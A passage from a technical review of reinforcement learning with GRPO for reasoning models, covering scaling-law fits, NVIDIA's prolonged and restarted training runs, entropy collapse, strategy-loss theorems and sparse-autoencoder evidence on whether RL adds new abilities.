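After training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from a stronger reasoner's solutions rose from 1.3% to 6.2% on AIME 2026, while the two models that were not distilled stayed at or near zero. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly amplifies abilities the model already has. Two passes over school word problems could hardly have taught competition mathematics, so the result supports their conclusion only for short runs on easy data.

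### Which runs could separate the laws

The three laws predict very different gains from longer training. Under the exponential law, a run that has made 95% of its gain would gain nothing visible from ten times the compute. Under the power law, the 72-billion-parameter model would gain 9 more points. The sigmoid predicts a gain between these two, since its last few points arrive slowly.

The runs behind the power law and the exponential law were all too short to decide between them. Tan and colleagues trained for about 100 steps and got equally good fits with and without a floor. For their 72-billion-parameter model, the two formulas would have to give different predictions by about 10,000 steps, and probably much sooner.

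The exponential studies stopped after one or two passes over their data. *Predictive Scaling Laws for Efficient GRPO Training of Large Reasoning Models* reports negligible gains after about 80% of the first pass and recommends stopping around there. That would have missed most of the improvement in Khatri and colleagues' longest run, where the model had made only about a quarter of its fitted gain after one full pass, or roughly 5,500 GPU-hours.

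That run is also the only one here that can test the power law. With an asymptote of 1.0, Khatri and colleagues' alternative formula is the same equation as the law that Tan and colleagues fitted for a single model, and performance during the second 50,000 GPU-hours fell below that curve. So for one 8-billion-parameter model and one recipe, the failure rate stopped falling as a power of compute. No one has run the larger Qwen models long enough to find out whether the same happens with them.

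## A small model trained for thousands of steps, stalled and restarted

The runs behind the power law ended after about 100 steps, too early to show whether a plateau would follow. NVIDIA researchers trained one small model with RL for thousands of steps, saw it stall, and restarted it from the stalled checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) with a different training recipe. This comes close to the direct test of a ceiling, which is to change only the training method and see whether the plateau moves.

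### Eight runs, one after another

*Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the first part of the work, about 16,000 GPU-hours of RL on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The starting model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions from R1, its large reasoning model. It had therefore already learned R1's way of working through a problem, unlike the raw pretrained models that Yue and colleagues mostly tested.

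The training set held about 136,000 problems of five kinds.

| Kind of task | Problems | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40,000 | 1 or 0 |
| Programming | 24,000 | share of test cases passed |
| Science | 25,000 | 1 or 0 |
| Logic puzzles (96 tasks) | 37,000 | partial credit |
| Following instructions | 10,000 | partial credit |

At each step, the model wrote 16 rollouts of up to about 8,000 tokens for each of 256 problems, and training made four parameter updates. The algorithm was GRPO with modifications, one of which drops any problem the model gets right every time or wrong every time. The whole effort would have taken about three weeks on 32 GPUs.

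It was not one continuous run. The researchers watched a validation set and stepped in whenever progress stopped:

- Run 1 left out the instruction-following problems. Scores rose, then became unstable and fell.
- Run 2 reset the reference copy (explained below) and continued with the same settings. Scores improved again.
- Run 3 added the instruction-following problems. It ended when the model began repeating its answers and failing to stop.
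- Runs 4 and 5 penalised answers that did not end properly. Gains tailed off towards the end.
- Runs 6 and 7 doubled the rollouts to 32 per problem and included two more resets. Scores rose again.
- Run 8 went back to 16 rollouts and doubled the length limit to 16,000 tokens. Hard mathematics such as AIME barely improved, while other domains gained more.

The training recipe changed at nearly every stage, so nobody could fit a scaling law to this sequence. But several times in a row, performance plateaued and then rose again when the researchers changed something other than the model.

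### Why resetting the reference copy helped

The KL term in this recipe compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. For a given piece of text, let r be the probability that the copy assigns to it divided by the probability that the current model assigns to it. The penalty is an average of

r − ln r − 1

multiplied by a small weight, β, of 0.0001. If the model and the copy agree, r is 1 and the penalty is zero. If training has made the text three times as likely, r is 1/3 and the expression is about 0.43. If training has made it 100 times as likely, the expression is about 3.6.

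During a long run, the penalty keeps the model's answers varied, which delays entropy collapse, and stops the model from drifting towards text that earns reward by accident. But it penalizes every change, including useful ones. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the KL term came to dominate the training objective as the model moved away from its copy, which shrank the updates. A reset replaces the old copy with the current model, so every r returns to 1, the penalty falls to zero, and the model can move freely again.

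The best evidence that resets help comes from runs 1 and 2. When the researchers extended run 1 without a reset, scores on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, dropped sharply. When they reset and resumed with the same settings, scores kept rising. Later resets coincided with changes to the data, the rewards or the number of rollouts, so the effect of those resets alone is unknown. Each reset also cleared the optimiser's running averages of past updates, so even the comparison between runs 1 and 2 involves two changes.

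A penalty this weak should not have set a low ceiling. Chen and colleagues calculated that a β of 0.001, ten times as strong, hardly affects where training ends up. The stalls were therefore probably caused by the sudden spikes in KL that the researchers saw, rather than by the model settling at the best trade-off between reward and penalty. The penalty grows fastest for text to which the copy assigns a much higher probability than the current model does. At r = 100 the expression is about 94, compared with 3.6 for an equal change in the other direction. A few such passages could dominate an update.

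### Which gains point to new abilities

Averaged over benchmarks, single-attempt scores rose by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science and 18.1 in following instructions. The average score on logic puzzles rose by 54.8 points. (The results section of the same report gives slightly different figures for some of these, such as 15.7 for mathematics.)

The puzzle gain is the largest and the hardest to interpret. The puzzle checker looks for an answer between special tags, but the starting model kept using the boxed format that is usual in mathematics, despite instructions, so it scored badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, a later post, lists a puzzle score of 59.06 for the 2,000-step model, which suggests that the starting model scored only about 4. Scores on the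 easy puzzles became high, and much of that rise came from the model learning to put its answers in the tags, which RL soon taught it to do.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the NVIDIA models, retested the puzzles with clearer instructions and a more forgiving way of extracting answers. On a hard version of graph colouring, which means colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour, the starting model now solved 12% of questions in one attempt and the trained model 96%. With 2,048 attempts per question, both reached 100%. Training made the model much more reliable, but the starting model could already solve every question.

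On three other puzzle tasks (BoxNet, one-dimensional pattern puzzles and graph colouring with 20 points), the trained model instead kept its lead at the largest number of attempts that Wu and colleagues tried. They offer two hypotheses. RL may have made the model more reliable at combining steps that the starting model could already do separately, or it may have taught the model to write its solutions in the required form, since even the more forgiving checker could reject a messy answer. If the first hypothesis is right, RL could have made a practically unreachable solution common without teaching the model any single new step.

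The researchers report that the model often made no meaningful progress on puzzles about abstract patterns, code, cognition and games. They attribute this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and think that additional fine-tuning data may be needed to get the model started. A successor model trained for 3,000 steps scored 5% on abstract patterns and 26% on games, compared with 97% on algebra. Failures like these are expected under the reweighting account, because RL has nothing to amplify where the starting model almost never succeeds. Another possible cause is too little training data, since the training set averaged fewer than 400 problems per puzzle task.

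The mathematics and programming gains are better evidence of real improvement, because the checker's format was not the obstacle there. They may still be slightly inflated, because the researchers decided when to step in using a validation set that included parts of AIME 2024, Codeforces and the science test, all of which also counted towards the final results. A handful of such decisions could raise the scores a little but would hardly explain a gain of 14 points.

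### The stall at 3,000 steps

NVIDIA designed the successor, ProRL v2, to test whether such a model keeps improving. *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes 3,000 training steps on the same five kinds of task. The reference copy now resets every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL spikes or validation scores stall, while the optimiser keeps its running averages. A bonus for shorter answers switches on for 100 updates and off for 500. NVIDIA presented the results as sustained improvement and as evidence that long RL expands what a model can do.

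Scores rose modestly between the 2,000-step and 3,000-step models, from 60.1 to 61.7 in mathematics, from 51.4 to 52.0 in programming and from 59.1 to 61.3 on puzzles. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra steps, because NVIDIA lists the earlier model as trained with a 16,000-token limit and the later one with 8,000.

Liu and colleagues continued training from the 3,000-step checkpoint. With the earlier setting of 16 rollouts per problem, the mathematics score rose slightly to 62.1 after 225 more steps and was 62.0 after 535. Puzzle scores rose by 0.8 points and then lost most of that gain, mainly on algorithmic puzzles. Programming still improved slowly. They set out to show that this plateau and slight decline came from too few rollouts. Their alternative, BroRL, samples 512 rollouts per problem.

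### What one update does to the correct answers

The argument for more rollouts rests on a theorem about a single update. The theorem assumes that each answer is one token from the model's vocabulary and that every token is either correct or wrong. The model draws N tokens, and the update rewards the correct ones and penalises the wrong ones. Tokens it did not draw have a reward of zero, but their probabilities still change because probabilities must sum to 1.

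The theorem gives the change in the total probability of the correct tokens, Q⁺:

change in Q⁺ = (η/N) · [ (Rc − S)·Q⁻·A + (S − Rw)·Q⁺·B + S·(Q⁺·U⁻ − Q⁻·U⁺) ]

Here η is the learning rate, Rc and Rw are the rewards for correct and wrong tokens (Rw is zero or negative), and Q⁻ is the total probability of the wrong tokens. A is the sum of the squared probabilities of the correct tokens drawn, and B is the same sum for the wrong tokens drawn. U⁺ and U⁻ are the sums for the correct and wrong tokens not drawn. S is the sum of the drawn tokens' probabilities, each multiplied by the token's reward, so it is positive when correct tokens dominate the sample and negative when wrong ones do.

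The term with A comes from pushing up the correct tokens drawn, which takes probability from the wrong ones. The term with B comes from pushing down the wrong tokens drawn, which releases probability to the correct ones. Neither term can be negative. The term with U⁺ and U⁻ covers the tokens the model did not draw, and it can have either sign. When S is negative, the update pushes all the undrawn tokens up slightly, and the most likely ones gain the most. If a common wrong answer is among them, it may gain more than the correct one.

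As an invented example, suppose the correct answer has a probability of 30%, a common wrong answer 60% and a rare wrong answer 10%, with rewards of +1 and −1. The table leaves out the factor η/N.

| Part of the change | Model draws only the rare wrong answer | Model draws all three answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers drawn | 0 | +0.0882 |
| Wrong answers drawn | +0.0027 | +0.0666 |
| Answers not drawn | −0.0045 | 0 |
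| Total | −0.0018 | +0.1548 |

When the sample contains only the rare wrong answer, the update makes the correct answer less likely, because most of the probability it frees goes to the common wrong answer. Once the model has sampled all three answers, the harmful part of the update disappears.

More rollouts make this more likely. With N rollouts, a token with probability p contributes p²(1−p)^N on average to the undrawn sums. For p = 0.01, that is 85% of its maximum with 16 rollouts and 0.6% with 512. Liu and colleagues also ran a simulation with 128,000 tokens, 10,000 of them correct. Larger samples raised the total probability of the correct tokens faster, and with a very large sample no correct token lost probability. They base their claim that RL can acquire new knowledge without forgetting the old on this simulation.

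The theorem is sound, but it fits the actual training only loosely. The harmful update in the example could not have happened in the recipe that stalled, because that recipe subtracts each group's average reward and drops groups in which every rollout fails. A sample of only wrong answers would therefore produce no update. Subtracting the average also brings S close to zero whenever the share of correct rollouts matches the probability of drawing them, and when S is near zero, the undrawn tokens hardly matter even in a small sample. The theorem identifies a possible cause of the stall but does not show that it was the cause.

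The theorem also favours neither view of the gains. In its setting, every correct token has some probability from the start, and the update moves probability towards the correct tokens that the model draws. A correct token too rare to turn up in 512 draws gets no direct reward. The theorem proves that, with enough samples, reweighting moves in the right direction.

### Results of the restart

Liu and colleagues continued training from the same checkpoint with both recipes, and NVIDIA later extended the run with 512 rollouts. The scores are single-attempt averages, and the hours are the time taken on 64 GPUs.

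| Rollouts per problem | Extra steps | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| 16 | 225 | 56.3 | 62.08 | 52.26 | 62.10 |
| 16 | 535 | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| 512 | 107 | 98.1 | 62.62 | 53.31 | 62.71 |
| 512 | 191 | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |
| 512 | 419 | 393.9 | 63.66 | 56.64 | 63.40 |

After 98 hours, the model trained with 512 rollouts scored higher in all three columns than one trained for 134 hours with 16. It then kept improving, though unevenly. Its programming score rose about 1.3 points in the first 100 hours and then roughly 1.1 points per 100 hours until the end. Its puzzle score rose 1.4 points in the first 98 hours but only 0.3 in the last 220, nearly flattening again. The pattern for mathematics fell between these two.

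Nearly all of the gain in the mathematics average also came from one benchmark, AIME 2024, where the score rose from 49.6% to 57.5% in the first 191 steps. Over the same steps, two of the other five benchmarks rose by about a point, one fell by 1.5 points, and two stayed within 0.4 points of where they began. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so its gain is equivalent to two or three more correct answers. The programming gain is more convincing because all four benchmarks rose, by between 1.6 and 3.1 points.

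The model trained with 512 rollouts scored an average of 0.33 points higher than the model trained with 16 across more than 10,000 test problems, after about 140 hours of training for each recipe. In a paired test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than one in a million. The test shows that this 512-rollout model is slightly better than this 16-rollout model, but one run of each recipe isn't enough to estimate how much the difference would vary between repeat runs.

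### Compute, batch size and the length limit

Sampling more rollouts per problem produced usable data faster. With 16 rollouts per problem, 41% of rollouts belonged to problems with mixed results, and the recipe sampled about 1,200 problems to get the 512 useful ones needed for each step. With 512 rollouts per problem, 62% of rollouts were useful, and generation ran at 72.4 rollouts per second, compared with 36.5 for the smaller groups. The hours in the table imply that the larger groups produced about 2.2 times as many rollouts per hour that were used in an update.

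Even with 512 attempts at each problem, the model got every attempt right or every attempt wrong on the remaining 38%, and so learned nothing from those problems.

The full restart took 394 hours on 64 GPUs, or about 25,000 GPU-hours, more than the whole first project had used. It raised scores by 2.0 points in mathematics, 4.6 in programming and 2.1 on puzzles. Gains of this size from that much compute are as consistent with strongly diminishing returns as with getting past a ceiling.

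BroRL increased the batch size and learning rate as well as the number of rollouts per problem. Each step used 128 problems with 512 rollouts each, or 65,536 rollouts in all, eight times the earlier 8,192. The researchers scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which raised it about 2.8 times. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, larger batches raised the plateau, while dividing a fixed batch differently between problems and rollouts made no consistent difference. BroRL's advantage could therefore come from larger batches rather than more rollouts per problem. A run with 16 rollouts on each of 4,096 problems would have separated the two explanations, but Liu and colleagues compared only 16 and 512 rollouts and did not vary the total batch separately. They name the lack of intermediate values as a limitation.

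The length limit is a further confound. The checkpoint had trained with 8,192 tokens, and the researchers raised this to 16,384 "for all subsequent training phases". They also write that the comparison run, with 16 rollouts, used the original recipe, so it is unclear whether that run had the longer limit. If it did not, part of the gap between the recipes comes from the difference in limits. If it did, the comparison between recipes is fair, but the longer limit could still explain part of each model's rise above the checkpoint. The tests allowed 32,000 tokens, and NVIDIA reports that both models' mathematics answers averaged about 16,000 tokens, twice the checkpoint's original training limit.

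The evidence doesn't show clearly how much the limit matters. Doubling it in run 8 of the earlier project improved AIME scores only marginally, which suggests a small effect on the benchmark that rose most here. But in Khatri and colleagues' runs, longer rollouts raised the asymptote by 3.5 points, more than the restart's entire gain in mathematics.

### New problems in place of more rollouts

In *Golden Goose*, a second group (Lu, Acuna and colleagues, 2026) restarted the same 3,000-step checkpoint without changing the number of rollouts. They found that only about 25% of the checkpoint's 136,000 training problems still produced a mixture of right and wrong answers, and they added more than 700,000 new problems. They made these by giving GPT-5 textbook answers, olympiad proofs from a web forum and programming solutions that had no tests. GPT-5 hid an important passage in each one and wrote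 plausible but false alternatives. The model being trained had to choose the missing passage from nine options, so a program could check its answer.

Over about 1,100 further GPU-hours on new problems, the model gained 2.7 points in mathematics, 2.1 in programming and 3.5 in science. With the same recipe on the old problems, it gained 0.6, 1.0 and 0.1. If the two projects count GPU-hours in the same way, training on new problems improved mathematics more than BroRL did, using less than a twentieth of the compute. Most of the test benchmarks were not multiple-choice, so the gains did not come simply from practice at picking options.

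Lu and colleagues estimate that about 70% of the problems in the new set are useful. That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model guessing at random among nine options would be right 11% of the time and would produce mixed results in about 85% of groups of 16. Some of the learning signal may therefore come from lucky guesses. The new tasks also bring in information from outside the model, as the teacher's solutions did in the curriculum study, because the correct option is a passage from somebody else's solution.

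The gains are also relevant to the plateau in Khatri and colleagues' longest run, which nobody tested with fresh problems. Here, a different model that seemed to have stopped improving began to improve again when it was given new tasks. Stronger models may stop benefiting from a problem set sooner. When Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the old data, its average mathematics score rose from 68.2% to 71.7% in 333 steps, then fell to 70.4% over the next 156. Adding the new tasks at step 333 instead raised it to 73.8% over 270 steps.

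### The room left for reweighting

Two different changes raised the model's performance above its plateau at 3,000 steps, so the plateau was not its limit. One of them added no new training problems. Differences in batch size and length limit make it harder to tell why BroRL worked, but they don't support the idea of a fixed ceiling, since neither is a property of the starting model.

The restart is weak evidence that the model did more than reweight its existing solutions. Even if training only reweights, taking more samples per problem should help, because training can amplify a rare solution only after the model has written it, and a group of 512 samples includes many that a group of 16 would miss. Liu and colleagues' advice to explore more broadly when progress stalls would be good either way.

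Given many attempts, the original distilled model could also solve far more problems than the restarted model solved in one. Wu and colleagues gave the original model 8,192 attempts at each problem in the same six mathematics benchmarks, and it solved about 90% on average. BroRL's best single-attempt average is 63.7%. Lucky guesses inflate the original model's scores on the two AIME sets, but without those sets it still reaches 91%, against 71% for BroRL after 191 steps. In principle, reweighting answers the original model could already produce could have supplied many times the restart's gain.

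One of those benchmarks, Minerva, has its own ceiling. Starting models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters all solved exactly 71.7% of its problems when given thousands of attempts. Models of such different strength are unlikely to share a limit, so many of the remaining problems probably have faulty reference answers or answers that the checker cannot recognise.

The 3,000-step model that BroRL started from could solve fewer problems than the distilled model it was trained from. Wu and colleagues tested both on 3,404 questions in mathematics, science, programming, factual knowledge and language, with up to 8,192 attempts per question. The trained model solved 48 questions that the distilled model had not, but failed on 175 that the distilled model had solved. Chance alone would produce about as many gains as losses, so most of the net loss is real. In programming, where lucky guesses are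 unlikely to pass the tests, an earlier version of the trained model also lost more problems than it gained. Some of BroRL's improvement may therefore come from recovering solutions that the previous 3,000 steps had suppressed.

Liu and colleagues report only single-attempt scores for the restarted model, so it is unclear whether the original model could already solve the same problems given enough attempts. One could test this directly by giving the original distilled model several thousand attempts at each programming problem that BroRL solves but its 3,000-step checkpoint does not.

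## Plateaus that come from lost exploration

Liu and colleagues blamed the stall at 3,000 steps on too few rollouts per problem. RL also tends to reduce exploration over time, even with a fixed number of rollouts, because making one answer more likely makes others less likely.

Researchers measure the variety in a model's answers by its entropy. At each point in an answer,

entropy = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over every token the model might write next and p is that token's probability. Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of the next token and 0.69 when it chooses evenly between two. Researchers call a large fall during training entropy collapse.

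### How the learning signal disappears

Answers the model already favours appear most often in each group of rollouts, so they gain the most from training. Approaches that did not appear lose probability, even if they would have worked. Later groups therefore vary less, until all the rollouts on a problem take the same approach and either all pass or all fail. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal, so the learning curve flattens.

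Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, traced the entropy collapse to the tokens that training rewards. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Entropy fell to 0.015 when they used only tokens with positive or zero advantages, but was 0.88 when they used only tokens with negative or zero advantages. Rewarding a token lowers the probability of all the tokens the model could have chosen instead, while penalising it raises their probability.

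A hypothetical example shows how lost exploration can produce a plateau. Suppose a model can use either of two methods on any problem. Calculation always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, while listing cases always solves the remaining 40% and no others. The model starts by calculating 70% of the time. It could reach 100% accuracy by learning which method each problem needs, but suppose training shifts its general preference much faster than it teaches this distinction.

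| Share of answers that use calculation | Groups of 16 with mixed results | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 99.7% | 54.0% | 100% |
| 90% | 81.5% | 58.0% | 100% |
| 99% | 14.9% | 59.8% | 97% |
| 99.9% | 1.6% | 60.0% | 69% |

The pass rate levels off at 60%, although the starting model would have solved every problem within 256 attempts, a sampling ceiling of 100%. By the time of the plateau, fewer than 2% of groups contain both methods, so the model has almost no chance left to learn when to list cases. Reweighting alone could have closed the 40-point gap if the model had kept using both methods for longer.

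Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, proves a more general version for a simplified model with separate adjustable scores for every possible context. The size of the policy gradient, which drives learning, is at most twice the entropy, so very low entropy guarantees slow learning. A second result limits how far the model's reward on a problem can be from the best possible reward. That limit is proportional to the size of the gradient divided by the probability of the model's most likely correct answer. If that probability is tiny, the gradient can be close to zero while the model still fails the problem nearly every time. A flat curve is therefore evidence that the model is near the best possible reward only if it already gives correct answers a fair probability.

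### Nearly equal ceilings, unequal results

If RL only used up the abilities that a model already has, models that initially solve the same share of problems given many attempts should do about equally well after the same training. Aphale and Liu (2026) provide a test of this in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems with worked solutions and saved it at five points, from 1.0 to 5.8 passes through the data. They then trained each version with 400 steps of GRPO, using 8 rollouts per problem and no KL term. The table gives averages over three random seeds on 40 test problems.

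| Passes of fine-tuning | Entropy before RL | pass@1 before RL | pass@64 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 93.2% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 90.1% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 90.7% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 90.2% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 89.7% | 48.1% |

The pass@64 scores differ by less than two problems out of 40. More fine-tuning made the model slightly better on a single attempt but much worse at learning from RL. Developers usually pick the version with the highest pass@1, which here would have been the worst one to train with RL.

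Aphale and Liu explain the difference by the share of groups that carry no signal. If a model solves a problem with probability p, a group of g rollouts is uniform with probability

(1 − p)^g + p^g

With 8 rollouts, the probability that a group is uniform exceeds one half when p falls below 8.3%. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned model's pass@1 fell from 18.7% before RL to 8.5% at step 50 and 2.0% at step 200, where about 85% of groups would be uniform. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B went through the same procedure but started with a pass@1 between 35% and 41%, where the formula gives uniform groups at most 3% of the time. All four of its RL-trained versions improved slightly.

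This explains the model's decline less well than its failure to recover. At a pass@1 of 18.7%, the formula predicts that only 19% of groups are uniform (somewhat more if problems vary in difficulty), so most groups still carried a signal while the pass rate was halving. A missing signal would have left the pass rate unchanged, so something in the updates must have lowered it.

The size of the effect is also uncertain. The scores during training come from 20 answers per problem. When Aphale and Liu evaluated the trained models again with 128 answers, pass@10 was 59.7% for the least fine-tuned version and 55.3% for the most, a gap of 4 points compared with 32 during training. All five versions scored below their own starting points in this second evaluation. The number of answers can't explain the discrepancy, because their estimator of pass@10 gives the same result on average with 20 answers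 as with 128. Some of the discrepancy comes from comparing each model's peak with its final state, but in the run they describe in detail, the least fine-tuned model stayed within 5% of its peak until the end. The ranking is therefore better supported than the size of the differences, though it didn't fully hold in the second evaluation, where the version with 1.9 passes did best.

### Holding entropy up

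Rewarding variety directly, by adding an entropy bonus to the training objective, works well in robotics and games but has done little for language models. Shen argues that the bonus pushes all tokens towards equal probability, and a language model chooses among a hundred thousand or more tokens, nearly all of them nonsense at any given point. In a simulation with 100,000 possible actions, the bonus helped when 10 or 15 were correct but not when 5 or fewer were. Shen's alternative measures entropy only among the model's most likely tokens and adjusts the size of the bonus during training, which gave consistent gains in mathematics.

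Aphale and Liu ran into the same difficulty. They retrained their most heavily fine-tuned model with label smoothing, which makes a model keep a little probability on every token. The model's entropy became the highest in the study, but variety helps only if it includes plausible answers, and its pass@10 during RL never rose above 21.4%, compared with 52.7% without smoothing.

Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting level with a scheme from the earlier Skywork-OR1 project. The scheme applies an entropy bonus only while entropy is below a target, and it increases the bonus's weight at each step below the target and decreases it at each step above. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target, while accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising. Accuracy reached 34.0%, compared with 28.8% to 31.4% for three GRPO runs without entropy control. Scores can therefore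 rise without entropy falling.

The advantage of entropy control nearly disappears on a wider set of tests. Across five mathematics benchmarks, the model with entropy control averaged 45.4% on a single attempt, and the three without it averaged 44.1% to 45.0%. Jin and colleagues trained 19 versions, using different methods to raise or lower entropy. Grouping these versions by entropy shows where entropy made a difference.

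| Entropy | Versions | Average single-attempt score | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 4 | 42.3% to 45.5% | 67.7% to 71.3% |
| 0.02 to 0.1 | 5 | 42.2% to 45.1% | 69.4% to 73.2% |
| Above 0.1 | 10 | 42.7% to 45.7% | 72.0% to 75.8% |

Single-attempt scores are almost the same in every row, although entropy varied sixtyfold between the extremes. But all four models whose entropy collapsed solved fewer problems within 64 attempts than any of the ten with the highest entropy. Entropy collapse therefore does not explain why single-attempt accuracy stopped near 45% in these runs. It might still limit a longer run, because a model that solves fewer problems within many attempts has fewer rare successes to learn from.

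### Whether losing strategies must lower accuracy

In some long runs, accuracy falls instead of leveling off. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, trained Qwen and Phi models with five common recipes. In every case, accuracy on AIME 2026 rose for a while and then dropped abruptly. The paper offers a mathematical argument that such a drop is nearly inevitable.

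The argument concerns strategies, which are defined by how training updates affect answers. Two answers to a problem belong to the same strategy if updates that make one more likely also make the other more likely, and if both respond in much the same way to updates on all the other answers examined. On MATH problems, these groups largely matched the solution methods that another language model identified in the answers.

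According to their first theorem, training with GRPO or its relatives DAPO and GSPO, without a KL term, will with high probability soon put nearly all of the probability for a given problem on one strategy and keep it there. The theorem assumes that the training and test problems come from the same source, that accuracy stays strictly between 0% and 100%, that the answers are long, and that the learning rate is small. The inverse of the learning rate must be far larger than the answer's length in tokens but far smaller than the cube of that length, as with a learning rate of one in a million and answers of 1,000 tokens.

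The second theorem gives a minimum number of usable strategies that a model needs:

usable strategies ≥ constant × m × N^(P − γ)

N is the number of test problems, P is the accuracy, m is the smallest number of strategies that the starting model has for any problem, and γ is an upper limit on the chance that an answer to one problem is also the right answer to another. The theorem assumes that γ is small and that every strategy starts with a reasonable share of the probability. If accuracy requires a minimum number of strategies and training keeps removing them, accuracy must eventually fall.

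The first theorem fits the gradual loss of variety that others have measured. The second is harder to accept, because a model that solved each problem by one reliable method would score 100%. The first theorem concerns the strategies for a single problem, while the second counts strategies over the whole test set. With N = 500, m = 4 and γ close to zero, an accuracy of 70% requires about 310 strategies if the unstated constant is 1. A model with one strategy for each of the 500 problems would have enough, provided that strategies for different problems count separately. At 80% the minimum rises to about 577, which is more than one per problem, so whether there is a conflict depends on the size of the constant.

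Huang and colleagues expect some runs to avoid the drop, since the first theorem holds only with high probability. They also report an exception on GPQA, a set of science questions with four options each, where answers often coincide and γ is close to 1. The theory predicts this exception, but the format would soften a drop anyway, because a model that reasons badly can still get a quarter of the answers right by guessing. The longest run by Khatri and colleagues levelled off without dropping. Its loss function, CISPO, is not one of the three that the theorem covers, so the run does not refute the theorem, but it shows that long RL need not end in a drop.

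Their remedy, Mesh Learning, gives better evidence that a plateau can come from lost strategies. Another language model names four different methods for each training problem, and the model being trained writes four groups of rollouts, one starting with each method. A penalty holds back any method whose probability is growing faster than the others'. Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on AIME 2026 after this training, compared with 43.3% for the best standard recipe, and its lead was larger with 128 attempts per problem. Supplying the methods without the penalty left the score at 43.3%, so the suggested methods did not produce the gain on their own, though they may have contributed once the penalty kept them in use.

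A drop in variety can also be a misleading sign of lost exploration. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, one heavily trained model learned to write only the bare answer to its training problems, which shortened its responses from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high. It still wrote solutions of normal length on problems outside the training set.

### A plateau caused by the learning rate

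In the same study, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's progress faded because the training schedule reduced the learning rate towards zero over the first run, not because of lost variety. Restarting with a constant learning rate overcame this plateau.

The researchers wanted to know what changes inside a model during RL. A language model represents text as long lists of numbers called activations, and a sparse autoencoder rewrites each list as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as an arithmetic operator or the start of a new paragraph. Separate autoencoders number their features differently, so the researchers trained a single autoencoder on activations from the starting model and all the later checkpoints, which kept each feature's meaning the same throughout training.

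About ten features changed substantially, mostly in the last layers. Those that strengthened responded to line breaks, mathematical notation and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Those that weakened responded to connecting words and to the things and units named in a problem. About 86% of the total strengthening occurred in the first 50 steps. But the dictionary left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed changes in the reasoning itself.

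To separate formatting from reasoning, the researchers used three measures. The strict score counts a right answer only if it is inside the markers that the training reward checks for. The lenient score counts a right answer in any form. The third measure is the share of all answers, correct or not, that use the markers.

| Version of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | Strict | Lenient | Uses the markers |
|---|---|---|---|
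| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with the strengthened features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After the first RL run | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| After 2,000 further steps | 40.8% | 40.8% | 98.3% |

The first run more than tripled the strict score but raised the lenient score by only 3 points. The model could already work out most of the answers that the run appeared to teach it. Adding the strengthened features to the untrained model's activations had about the same effect as the run. For short runs, this is good evidence for the reweighting account.

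The restart supports the other side, because the lenient score also rose. The text reports a rise from 30.0% at the plateau to 40.8%, but the accompanying table lists 30.0% as the starting model's score. The table is probably right, because the model that scored 30.0% used the markers in only 10.8% of its answers, compared with 53.3% after the first run. The discrepancy barely affects the gain, since the lenient score after the first run was 30.8%. The published error ranges suggest a test of about 120 problems, on which a rise from 30.0% to 40.8% is 13 more correct answers. This is suggestive, but a larger test could show a considerably smaller gain.

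The finding that the starting model could already solve all 29 newly solved word problems within 64 samples comes from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Before RL, this model got them wrong when it always chose the likeliest token, but with sampling it solved them 23.5% of the time on a single attempt and 91% of them within 16 attempts, so they were already nearly within its ability. The researchers did not repeat the test on the problems that the other model learned to solve during its 2,000-step restart, which are the ones that could show a new ability.

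Their last experiments looked for features responsible for the reasoning. They found a small set linked to arithmetic, and removing it from a trained model lowered the lenient score on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed the score by less than a point. Adding the arithmetic features to the starting model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points gained from RL. These features stayed active throughout an answer in the trained model but faded as the answer went on in the starting model. The starting model therefore had the features needed for the calculation but did not keep them working together. On the reweighting account, RL made an existing process last longer, while on the opposing account, keeping that process going to the end of a long solution is itself the new ability.

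## Chess models from 5 million to 1 billion parameters

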